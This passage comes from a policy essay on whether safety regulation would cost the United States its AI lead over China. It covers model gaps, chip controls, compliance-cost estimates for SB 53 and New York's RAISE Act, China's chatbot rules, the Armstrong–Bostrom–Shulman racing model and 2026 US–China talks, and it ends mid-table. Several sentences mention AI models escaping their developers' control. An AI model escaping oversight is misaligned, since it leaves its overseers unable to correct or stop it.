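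China looks strongest in research papers, with 41% of the top ones by the Index's count. But American companies now keep many of their best ideas secret, so papers are a poor guide to what each country knows. China's share of researchers depends on whether they are counted by where they trained or where they work. The think tank MacroPolo studied the top fifth of authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 47% had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, but only 28% worked there. Many of those who had left China worked in the United States, so immigration policy also affects how the two countries compare.

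Chinese models lead by one measure of use, but that measure covers a small and unrepresentative part of the market. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing VC, reports that Chinese models account for most of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. The article treats this as proof that China has "already won the open layer". OpenRouter handles a little over 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a week, while Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts models for customers, processes over 40 trillion a day. OpenRouter's users are also the most likely to shop around for a cheap model. Most users of ChatGPT or Claude go straight to the company that makes it, so their use doesn't appear in OpenRouter's figures. And when an American company hosts a Chinese open-weight model, the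 chips and much of the revenue are American.

### Have the chip limits widened the gap?

The effect of the chip limits is hard to isolate because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. Epoch's series begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't show how the lag changed when they took effect. Since then the lag has moved up and down without growing steadily, even as American companies bought far more chips. The limits may have had little effect, they may have held back Chinese laboratories that would otherwise have caught up, or distillation and rented chips may have made up for most of the damage.

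The limits may matter more if computing power speeds up research. At OpenAI, the work done by AI agents rose about elevenfold, from half a working day per researcher per day in May 2026 to 5.7 working days in October, Huxiu reports. The number of experiments per active researcher rose much less, to 1.68 times its 2025 level. Even so, a laboratory that can run 68% more experiments should advance faster than one that can't run the agents.

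The clearest recent evidence comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new rule on overseas computing could delay the release until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all access to overseas computing.

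Zhipu's delay has already happened, while both effects of the chip rule are forecasts. The rule came too late to have caused much of the widening in the gap that Artificial Analysis measured by early December. The companies' insiders may be exaggerating, but a company trying to win customers and investors has little to gain from saying that its next model will be late.

Moonshot's forecast can be converted into an approximate lag by assuming that each of its models is six months behind on the day of release. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag grows from six months to 12 before the next release and averages nine. If it releases one every year, the lag grows to 18 months and averages 12. The national gap would widen by less if DeepSeek, Alibaba or MiniMax released a better model between Moonshot's releases, and by more if the same rule slowed all of them. *Beijing’s AI ambitions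 are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag under the new pressure at up to nine months, only slightly more than CAISI had measured in April.

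## Would regulation cost the United States its lead?

The best Chinese models are about four to eight months behind the best American ones. The third premise of the race argument is that a proposed rule would slow American developers enough to lose that lead, and whether this is true depends heavily on the rule. The safety laws that California and New York have passed probably delay developers by days or weeks. A licensing system that made researchers stop and wait could delay them by many months, and a six-month halt that China didn't join would delay them by six months.

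### What the rules cost developers

Reporting and testing duties mostly take up staff time. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and is much lighter than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required companies to have a way to fully shut down a model before training it, hire independent auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties for repeat violations could have reached 30% of a model's computing bill. SB 53 allows 15 days for reports, caps penalties at $1 million per violation and drops the pre-training duties, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, so it is little help in estimating what developers pay.

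Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the June 2025 draft of New York's RAISE Act and estimate how long a frontier company would need to comply. Their rough estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.6% of the $100 million it would cost to train the cheapest model covered by the draft.

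Asking language models for estimates is a weak method, since they have no inside knowledge of how a laboratory divides up its work. Official estimates aren't much better, though. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's BIS proposed a quarterly reporting rule and estimated that it would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each. Industry groups said that was far too low. When Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, put the question to three language models, they estimated about 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. But even if the highest New York figure is ten times too low, the cost would be only $5.6 million, a very small amount for a company spending billions on computing.

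The most detailed estimate for frontier models comes from Europe. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation in the EU. It assumed that a company would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, two rounds of outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system. This came to a little over €800,000 for a model that cost €61 million to build, or 1.34%, and about €1.4 million for one that cost €2 billion, or 0.07%. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and so had a reason to estimate low, but its staffing assumptions look generous. The larger weakness is that it left out delay, which would be expensive if a whole laboratory had to wait three months for those five people to finish.

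Most of the frightening European figures concern other rules, those for AI in "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Mueller (2021) predicted in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller's think tank also warned that compliance could cost a small business up to €400,000 for one product. CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute whose work the think tank had drawn on, replied that it had actually estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain one. A company would pay the full amount only if it made a high-risk product and had no such system already.

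Later estimates are similar in size. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost of compliance for a high-risk system at roughly $600,000 upfront and $100,000 a year. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (January 2026) still cites a 2021 estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's cost. These costs could matter a lot to a small company selling hiring software, but they are weak evidence of how fast OpenAI can train its next model.

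Europe's experience is still a reason to distrust low official estimates. The European Commission first estimated that a company would pay at most €10,000, and has since accepted that several of its figures could be too low. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, blames late technical standards and governments that were slow to name regulators. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and making other changes, which it said could save up to €429.5 million a year.

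Liability works differently, because a developer pays damages only after something goes wrong. A 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion judgment would cost $10 million a year on average, but a nervous developer might also delay a model's release for months, which is hard to predict. Liability can speed up useful research too. Navigating AI Risks, a newsletter on AI governance, gives the example of a 1974 law that limited what American cardholders owed for fraud. Payment networks had to absorb the losses, so they used neural networks to spot suspicious purchases, one of the technology's first commercial uses.

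Under licensing, a company can't release a model until a regulator approves it, so the wait is usually a bigger burden than the paperwork. China has tried this, and Baidu held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while regulators completed a security assessment, Abiri reports. However, a laboratory waiting for permission to release a model can usually keep using it internally and start training the next one, so it loses customers and revenue before the delay slows its research.

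Limits on data centres reduce computing power, the resource in which the United States is furthest ahead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time, halving America's would shorten that lead by about 30%, or roughly four to seven months. The effect of limits on training data is harder to estimate, because a developer can often buy a licence for work it is not allowed to take.

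### How many months a rule would cost

If China's pace stays fixed, a rule that slows American progress by a fraction *s* for *T* months shortens the American lead by *s* × *T* months, and a complete halt shortens it by the length of the halt. The slowdowns below are illustrative, and the starting lead of eight months is CAISI's estimate from April 2026.

| Illustrative rule | Lead lost | Lead remaining |
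|---|---|---|
| Testing duties that slow progress by 2% for 24 months | 0.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Licensing that slows progress by 10% for 24 months | 2.4 months | 5.6 months |
| A limit that halves American computing power | 3.6 to 7.2 months | 0.8 to 4.4 months |
| A six-month halt | 6 months | 2 months |

A rule would have to slow American progress by a third to erase an eight-month lead in two years. If the lead is only four months, a slowdown of a sixth would erase it over the same period, and a six-month halt would leave China two months ahead. The size of the lead therefore matters a great deal to the case for a halt but hardly affects the case for testing duties.

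Alexander thinks the burden of safety laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act is too small to matter. He estimated the yearly budgets of the nonprofit evaluators METR and Apollo Research at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed another $25 million for similar work at OpenAI. He guessed that GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the true cost to around ten times that, or 1%. He added another 1% for the measures he expected safety advocates to ask for next, outside audits and tracking the location of chips. By his estimate, these costs would reduce the largest model America can train from 10 times the size of China's best to about 9.8 times.

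That difference equals three to six days at his own rate for converting computing power into time. This is much less than the half-month in the table, because adding 2% to the cost of a model is a smaller burden than slowing all research by 2%.

The estimate depends heavily on Alexander's guess about GPT-6. If a frontier model costs $2 billion, as The Future Society assumed for the largest it considered, $25 million of testing is 1.25% of the cost and $250 million is 12.5%. The lead would then shrink by 19 to 37 days. So Alexander could be wrong by a factor of six and still be right that these laws wouldn't make the United States lose the race.

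He also compares safety laws with chip sales. The 31-fold American advantage that IFP forecast for 2026 would fall to tenfold if smuggling continued, and to about twofold if Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China advanced chips. If the two countries' total computing power followed the same pattern, the drop from tenfold to twofold would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months, far more than any safety law yet passed would.

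Alexander isn't sure that safety laws slow America down relative to China. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and protection against a runaway AI also helps against Chinese spies. Tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. A modest rule now might also prevent a much harsher one after a disaster. Alexander compares this with aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Navigating AI Risks compares it with the Fukushima accident, in which weak enforcement of safety rules led to a public backlash against Japan's nuclear industry. These benefits are plausible, but Alexander doesn't measure them, and SB 53 requires developers to describe their defences but doesn't set a standard for them.

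### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if three assumptions hold: the extra speed produces a durable lead, the rules are burdensome enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than unregulated development takes away.

Abiri rejects the idea of a durable lead because AI abilities spread quickly. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. Matching GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. Developers published the weights of about two-thirds of the foundation models released in 2023. The MMLU figure is poor evidence, since the best models were close to the maximum score. A lead can also last even though every ability spreads. Chinese models are still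 months behind because American models kept improving too. Abiri is right, though, that the first country to reach a particular ability has it to itself for only a few months, while a badly tested model could do permanent damage.

Abiri argues that well-designed regulation can make companies faster. Britain's financial regulator set up a "sandbox" in which firms could test new products under supervision, and this cut their authorisation time by 40%. Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more money. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months after later reforms. IBM says that adopting shared standards for recording where data came from cut its clearance time for outside data by 58%.

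These examples show that a good regulator works faster than a bad one, but not that a company moves faster with a regulator than without one, which is what opponents of AI rules deny. A median of 9.9 months is an impressive improvement for the Food and Drug Administration, but a regulator that took that long over each new AI model could use up the entire American lead. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, a different market. Direct estimates of what SB 53 and similar laws cost support his argument better than these comparisons do.

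Abiri objects to the third assumption because he thinks unregulated AI weakens national security in stages. He expects cheap disinformation and cyberattacks first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. But an American law does less to prevent the first two stages if attackers can use Chinese models. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, points out that New York's attorney general cannot practically force a Chinese developer with no American presence to comply. The firm asks whether the act therefore burdens American companies and leaves their rivals alone. It does to some extent, although the burden is small. Abiri's argument is stronger for accidents, because Chinese models have no bearing on whether an American laboratory loses control of its own.

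### How rules could cost more than this

A 2% slowdown means that a laboratory reaches each milestone 2% later than it would have, however fast the milestones come. Measured in months, the delay therefore doesn't compound once AI speeds up AI research, though people often say that even a small delay does. But the same delay leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Losing half a month leaves American models about 3% less capable if capability doubles every year, and about 29% less capable if it doubles every month.

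A fixed wait is more dangerous, because it takes up a growing share of the time as research gets faster. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to build each model, uses that model to help build the next, and must pass a one-month review before its researchers can use it. Each cycle takes seven months, and over two years the review sets the laboratory back 3.4 months. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the same review halves the laboratory's speed and sets it back 12 months over two years, more than the whole American lead. Dario Amodei believes that AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026, so opponents of licensing have good reason to worry about this. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act imposes such a review, and a regulator could avoid the problem by letting researchers use a model under supervision during testing.

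State rules can also add up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists frontier AI bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the California and New York laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and lets a new state office write further rules. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that the act has its own requirements on disclosing who owns a company.

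These laws differ but do not contradict each other. A company that reports every incident to both states within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit, so a second law of this kind costs much less than the first. New York also amended its act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says this may make it easier to comply with both. The worry about a patchwork therefore applies more to future laws than to the frontier laws of 2026. Europe shows how a patchwork could develop. The EU has introduced nearly 40 technology rules in six years, some of them overlapping, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*.

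The patchwork is already a bigger problem for companies that use AI than for companies that build it, as Alexander concedes. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as passed, required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions to check for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. California's proposed AB 1018 was so broad that the state's water board warned it might cover Excel workbooks. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* used language models to estimate its cost at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. That estimate is as shaky as the one for New York, but a rule that covers thousands of ordinary businesses can clearly cost the economy far more than one that covers a few AI developers. Such rules would do the most harm if the race is about diffusion, and then they deserve more of the attention that frontier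 safety laws get.

Unclear rules also burden companies, which can't plan for duties they don't understand. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed with the legislature to clarify it. So far, there is little sign that such doubts have kept money out of American AI. Private investment more than doubled in 2025, while states were writing AI laws. The EU has stricter rules and attracts only about 7.5% of the world's AI investment, but the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, blames Europe's wider lag in technology more on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy than on regulation.

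Banking is a clearer example of regulation burdening firms it wasn't aimed at. Abiri acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. Congress had aimed the law at Wall Street, but nine in ten small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of mortgage or credit. New York's legislature tried to avoid this problem by applying the heaviest duties in its AI law only to developers with large revenues, but a later legislature could lower the threshold.

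### Comparing the harms

The fifth premise compares losing to China with the harm a rule prevents, but a rule only changes how likely each one is. Suppose a rule lowers the probability of the harm by *r* and raises the probability of losing by *q*, and let *H* and *L* be how bad the harm and losing would be. Leaving aside compliance costs, the rule is worth having when *rH* is greater than *qL*, which is when losing is less than *r*/*q* times as bad as the harm.

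If a testing rule cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raised the chance of losing the race by half a point, rejecting it would be justified only if losing were more than four times as bad as the catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative, but the half-point would be about right if each month of lost lead raised the chance of losing by one point and the rule shortened the lead by half a month. At the same rate, a six-month halt would raise the chance of losing by 6 points, so it would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by 24 points to offer as good a trade-off as the testing rule.

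An opponent might say that the testing rule cuts the risk by only 0.2 points and raises the chance of losing by 2. On those estimates, rejecting the rule makes sense even if losing is only a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. The two sides are a factor of 40 apart even if they agree about how bad each outcome would be. Politicians who say that losing would be terrible are arguing about *L*, but much of the dispute is about *r* and *q*.

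There are serious doubts about *r*. Rinehart argues that training a model to behave well is better at preventing accidents than at stopping people who want to build weapons, and that the real danger is how easily those people can get the materials. If so, a testing rule does little against terrorism, though it could still help against a model that escapes its developer's control. SB 53 may do even less than the illustrative rule, since it mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing, which keeps its cost low but also limits how much it can improve safety.

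The dispute over *q* is about how many months of its lead the United States would lose to a rule, and how much each month matters. Alexander and Abiri have the stronger argument on disclosure and testing duties, and *q* could even be negative if better security keeps American model weights out of Chinese hands. Their critics are more convincing about a review that holds up research or a halt that China doesn't join.

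People also disagree about *H* and *L*, but the two tend to rise and fall together. Someone who expects superintelligence to give its owner lasting control of the world will think that losing would be a disaster, and should think the same of building superintelligence and failing to control it. Someone who sees AI as an ordinary technology has less to fear from either. Anyone who assigns a very large *L* and a small *H* has to believe both that AI will soon be powerful enough to dominate the world and that companies can be trusted to build it safely without rules.

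## If the United States slowed down, would China?

The fourth premise of the race argument is that China would not slow down if the United States did. For many rules, it hardly matters whether this is true. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) compares AI rules with pollution rules. Nobody thinks the United States should wait for China before limiting the smoke from its own power plants, because Americans breathe that smoke. Sunstein applies the same reasoning to AI that libels people, defrauds them or breaks into their computers. He favours a new federal commission to deal with such harms, as long as its rules don't stifle useful innovation or endanger American interests.

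Greenhouse gases are a harder case, because Chinese emissions harm Americans too. Sunstein points out that cutting American emissions still brings Americans some benefit. The same can be true of reducing the risk of AI accidents with worldwide effects. If the United States and China each independently have a 10% chance of causing a global disaster, the total risk is 19%. Halving the American risk would lower the total to 14.5%, even if China changed nothing.

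That benefit disappears if the American delay lets a less careful Chinese laboratory reach the dangerous technology first. A ban on superintelligence is the extreme case, because it protects Americans only if nobody else builds superintelligence. Matt Reardon objected in a comment on Sunstein's essay that the current debate is mostly about rules strong enough to guard against existential risks. The fourth premise matters a great deal for those rules.

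### China's own AI rules

China regulated chatbots at home without waiting for Washington. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, built up the system in stages:

1. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file a description of them and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch.
2. Since August 2023, a company has needed to pass a security assessment before it offers such a chatbot to the public in mainland China. The chatbot must uphold "core socialist values".
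3. A technical standard from 2024 tells companies how to test for this. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.
4. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, sound and video have had to carry labels, some visible to users and some hidden in the file's data.

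These rules control the AI content that reaches the Chinese public. The 2023 measures exempt research and services not offered to the mainland public, so a laboratory needs no approval to train a model of any size, use it internally or sell it abroad. A voluntary framework from September 2025 covers loss of control, but none of the four steps limits computing power or requires a company to prove that a model is controllable before training a bigger one.

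The approval step delayed products such as Baidu's ERNIE Bot. But Baidu kept working on the technology and announced the next version, ERNIE 4.0, about seven weeks after ERNIE Bot launched. By March 2025 the regulator had approved 346 generative AI services. The gap with American models has not grown steadily since 2023, so there is no clear sign that the rules slowed research.

Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues that China already has the kind of rules American executives are asking for. This is true of rules on chatbots and the labeling of AI content, but much less true of rules on the dangers that worry Dario Amodei. China's rules show that its government will delay a product for political reasons and has the officials to enforce the delay, but they are weak evidence that it would hold back frontier research.

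### How far China's pace depends on America's

China might slow down without deciding to, if its laboratories rely on American ones for ideas. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it kept most of the method secret but showed that a model could do much better by reasoning at length before it answered. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. A follower that knows an approach works can skip many that don't, and published research lets it skip more. American open-weight models, above all Meta's Llama, also gave many Chinese developers a starting point, though these developers now have good Chinese models to build on. Distillation makes Chinese developers depend on American models more directly, because it trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

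If China slows by a fraction *d* during an American halt of *H* months, the American lead shrinks by *H* × (1 − *d*) months. A six-month halt that also slows China by half shrinks the American lead by three months instead of six.

| How much China slows | Lead lost in a six-month halt | Left of an eight-month lead | Left of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6 months | 2 months | China 2 months ahead |
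| By a quarter | 4.5 months | 3.5 months | China half a month ahead |
| By half | 3 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| Completely | 0 months | 8 months | 4 months |

Nobody has measured *d*, and it probably rises during a halt. In the first months, Chinese laboratories could still copy American models that were already public, and they would run short of models to copy only as they caught up. A six-month halt might end before then. The effect also depends on which activities stop. If American companies kept doing research but stopped releasing models, Chinese laboratories would have no new American models to copy while the Americans moved ahead, and the American lead could grow.

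More evidence would help to estimate the fraction. If outsiders knew how many weeks of Zhipu's delay in late 2026 were caused by American companies blocking distillation, they could estimate how much Zhipu gains from copying. They could also test whether Chinese models generally do worse on tasks that American models refuse to help with, as Kimi K3 did on hacking.

The history of the gap is harder to interpret. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American ones, their progress should slow whenever they get close. A lag that has never closed fits that pattern, but also fits two countries advancing independently at the same speed. The best evidence would come from several months in which American companies released no better models. If Chinese models kept improving at their usual rate during that time, *d* would be close to zero.

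### A model of racing teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use game theory to work out how much safety competitors would give up to win an AI race. The model has these parts:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
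- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. It succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A large *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

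If two teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and *µ* = 1, each wins half the time when both choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε. Its expected payoff is *s* if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if it loses, where *e* is enmity, so the better odds of winning add ε*se* to its expected payoff. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts ε/2. The two effects are equal when *s* = 1/(2*e*). At full enmity (*e* = 1), both teams choose *s* = ½ and the chance of disaster is 50%, while at *e* = ½ they choose complete safety.

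The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams when *µ* = 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the outcome safer. The outcome is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are than when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. More teams usually make things worse too. With five teams, full enmity and no knowledge, the risk rises from 50% to 80%, which is a reason to worry about the race between American companies as well.

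The model gives some support to the case for a large American lead. Suppose both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level Δ lower, which would be worth *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between them. The follower stops competing when the two are equal, so the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to 1, and still win. Doubling the lead doubles this level, but so does halving the enmity. The lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to take more precautions.

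The model leaves out a lot. As the paper notes, it gives all teams the same level of enmity and has them choose once, whereas real competitors would keep adjusting to one another. Each team's capability is independent of the others', so no team learns by copying the leader. Only the first team to finish wins a prize, so the model assumes the first premise of the race argument and can't be evidence for it. The model also assumes that safety precautions always slow a team down, although better security can protect a lead. The teams can't sign an agreement or inspect each other. The result about knowledge covers only knowledge of capabilities, so it doesn't follow that governments should avoid inspecting each other's safety measures.

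### How race talk could start a race

Enmity is a fixed number in the model, but real governments form their view of a rival partly from what the rival says. A security dilemma could begin if American officials say they must dominate AI to be safe and Chinese officials conclude that the United States would use AI against them. China would then spend more on AI and develop it more secretly, and Americans would take the build-up as proof that they were right. Rendall and his co-authors warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold.

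A little direct evidence suggests that American talk of a race weakens the case for caution in China. The 2025 AI Action Plan, which opened by saying that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance", came out just before a large AI conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks of New America attended, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told one meeting the plan had made it very hard for people in China to advocate safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand. The Action Plan did not immediately set off a Chinese race to AGI. At the same conference China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and the government's AI+ plan a month later still focused on adoption.

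Chinese companies have shown more interest in self-improving AI since then, but it is hard to say how much American rhetoric contributed. DeepSeek's success gave them confidence, and chip controls probably mattered more than rhetoric. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators agree that further American curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. The commentators would have reason to say this even if the curbs were working, since the claim might persuade Washington to drop them.

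Amodei, who proposed a slowdown in September 2026, had also asked Washington to stop selling chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The state newspaper Global Times quoted experts who saw no real conflict between Americans for and against a slowdown, because both wanted to contain China (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). That is unfair to Amodei's safety concerns, but he did promise to preserve the American lead. This promise helps win support for a slowdown in Washington but gives Beijing a reason to refuse it.

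### The US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the two countries would set up a safety protocol, and that they could do so only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. U.S. and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports.

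Later that month the two presidents met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. It was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

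In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary didn't mention this, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week after the speech, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who worries that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

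Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation, and that this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention a military agreement. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

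None of these agreements limits how fast either country may develop AI. They show that the two governments can cooperate on risks while competing, but not that China would accept a slowdown. The American government has not offered one, so the Chinese government has not had to respond.

### Would China exploit restraint?

The case that China would not slow down starts with its incentives. A follower gains more from a rival's pause than from a joint one, because it can catch up while the rival stands still. Chinese advisers have also publicly rejected slowing down. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December 2026 that "Development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). China's record of keeping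 promises is mixed at best. Xi told President Obama in 2015 that China would not hack foreign companies for commercial secrets. The intrusions declined for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its word.

Gao's rejection of American calls to slow down is a good reason to doubt that China would follow an American halt out of goodwill, but it is weaker evidence that China would refuse a joint agreement. Trump had also rejected calls to slow down, and a Chinese official could cite his words as evidence that the United States would never restrain itself. Because each government can point to the other's refusal, any serious agreement would have to let each check that the other is complying.

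Checking whether both countries had slowed down would be difficult because, as Rendall and his co-authors note, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Inspectors could find large data centres from their buildings and electricity use, and could use chip sales to estimate roughly how many chips to look for. But the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and satellites cannot detect a better algorithm. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with what the developer had declared. Both governments would have to let foreigners examine some of their most valuable machines. Rendall and his co-authors also expect that, as algorithms improve, people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which nobody could monitor.

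An agreement can still be worth having if inspection is imperfect. If China secretly kept working at full speed during a joint halt and inspectors caught it after three months, the United States would lose about three months of its lead, plus the time it took to restart. A country eight months ahead could lose that much and still lead. But if the lead were four months and detection took five, China would be ahead before inspectors noticed.

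## How to score a warning about a rival's technology

The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1988), in *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?*, counted five waves of "declinism", or fear of American decline, since the 1950s. Phenomenal World's *Histories of Decline* (2026) links them to Sputnik (the Soviet satellite of 1957), the Vietnam War, the energy crisis of the 1970s and finally Japan. The decline predicted in each wave did not happen.

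Five failed warnings are too few to show that the fear of China is a sixth false alarm. If each wave had an independent 30% chance of being right, all five would still be wrong about 17% of the time. Only the Sputnik and Japan waves were mainly about a rival's technology. The American Interest's *Same Old Songs* (2009) adds that whatever helped the United States recover before may no longer be there. Huntington also counts each wave as simply right or wrong, although most warnings contain several claims.

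### Four claims in one warning

Someone who warns that a rival is about to take the lead usually makes four claims, and each needs its own score:

1. How good the rival's technology is now. Tests of its products can settle this, and so can its archives once they open.
2. When the rival will overtake. To score this, one needs a date and a measure of leadership, such as the number of missiles each side has.
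3. What being overtaken will cost. Direct evidence exists only if the overtaking happens.
4. Which remedy will prevent it. Scoring this means estimating what would have happened without the remedy.

People who warn about a rival's technology have often been right about one claim and wrong about another. The scientists who feared a German atomic bomb understood how terrible it would be but overestimated how close Germany was to building one. Americans who warned about Japan in the 1980s were right that its companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, but many were wrong about what would follow.

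David Sacks's warning of June 2026 also gets a mixed score. He put the American lead at six to nine months, close to the four to eight months that most tests showed, so his first claim scores well. He gave no date for China to overtake, so nobody can score the second. His remedy, avoiding overregulation, would do little for the lead if the rules in question delayed developers by only days or weeks.

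The proposed remedy deserves particular suspicion because evidence for the other three claims does not support it. Even if a rival is about to take the lead and this would do serious harm, a government could still subsidise the wrong industry.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

The claim about overtaking has four possible outcomes:

| | The rival overtakes | The rival does not overtake |
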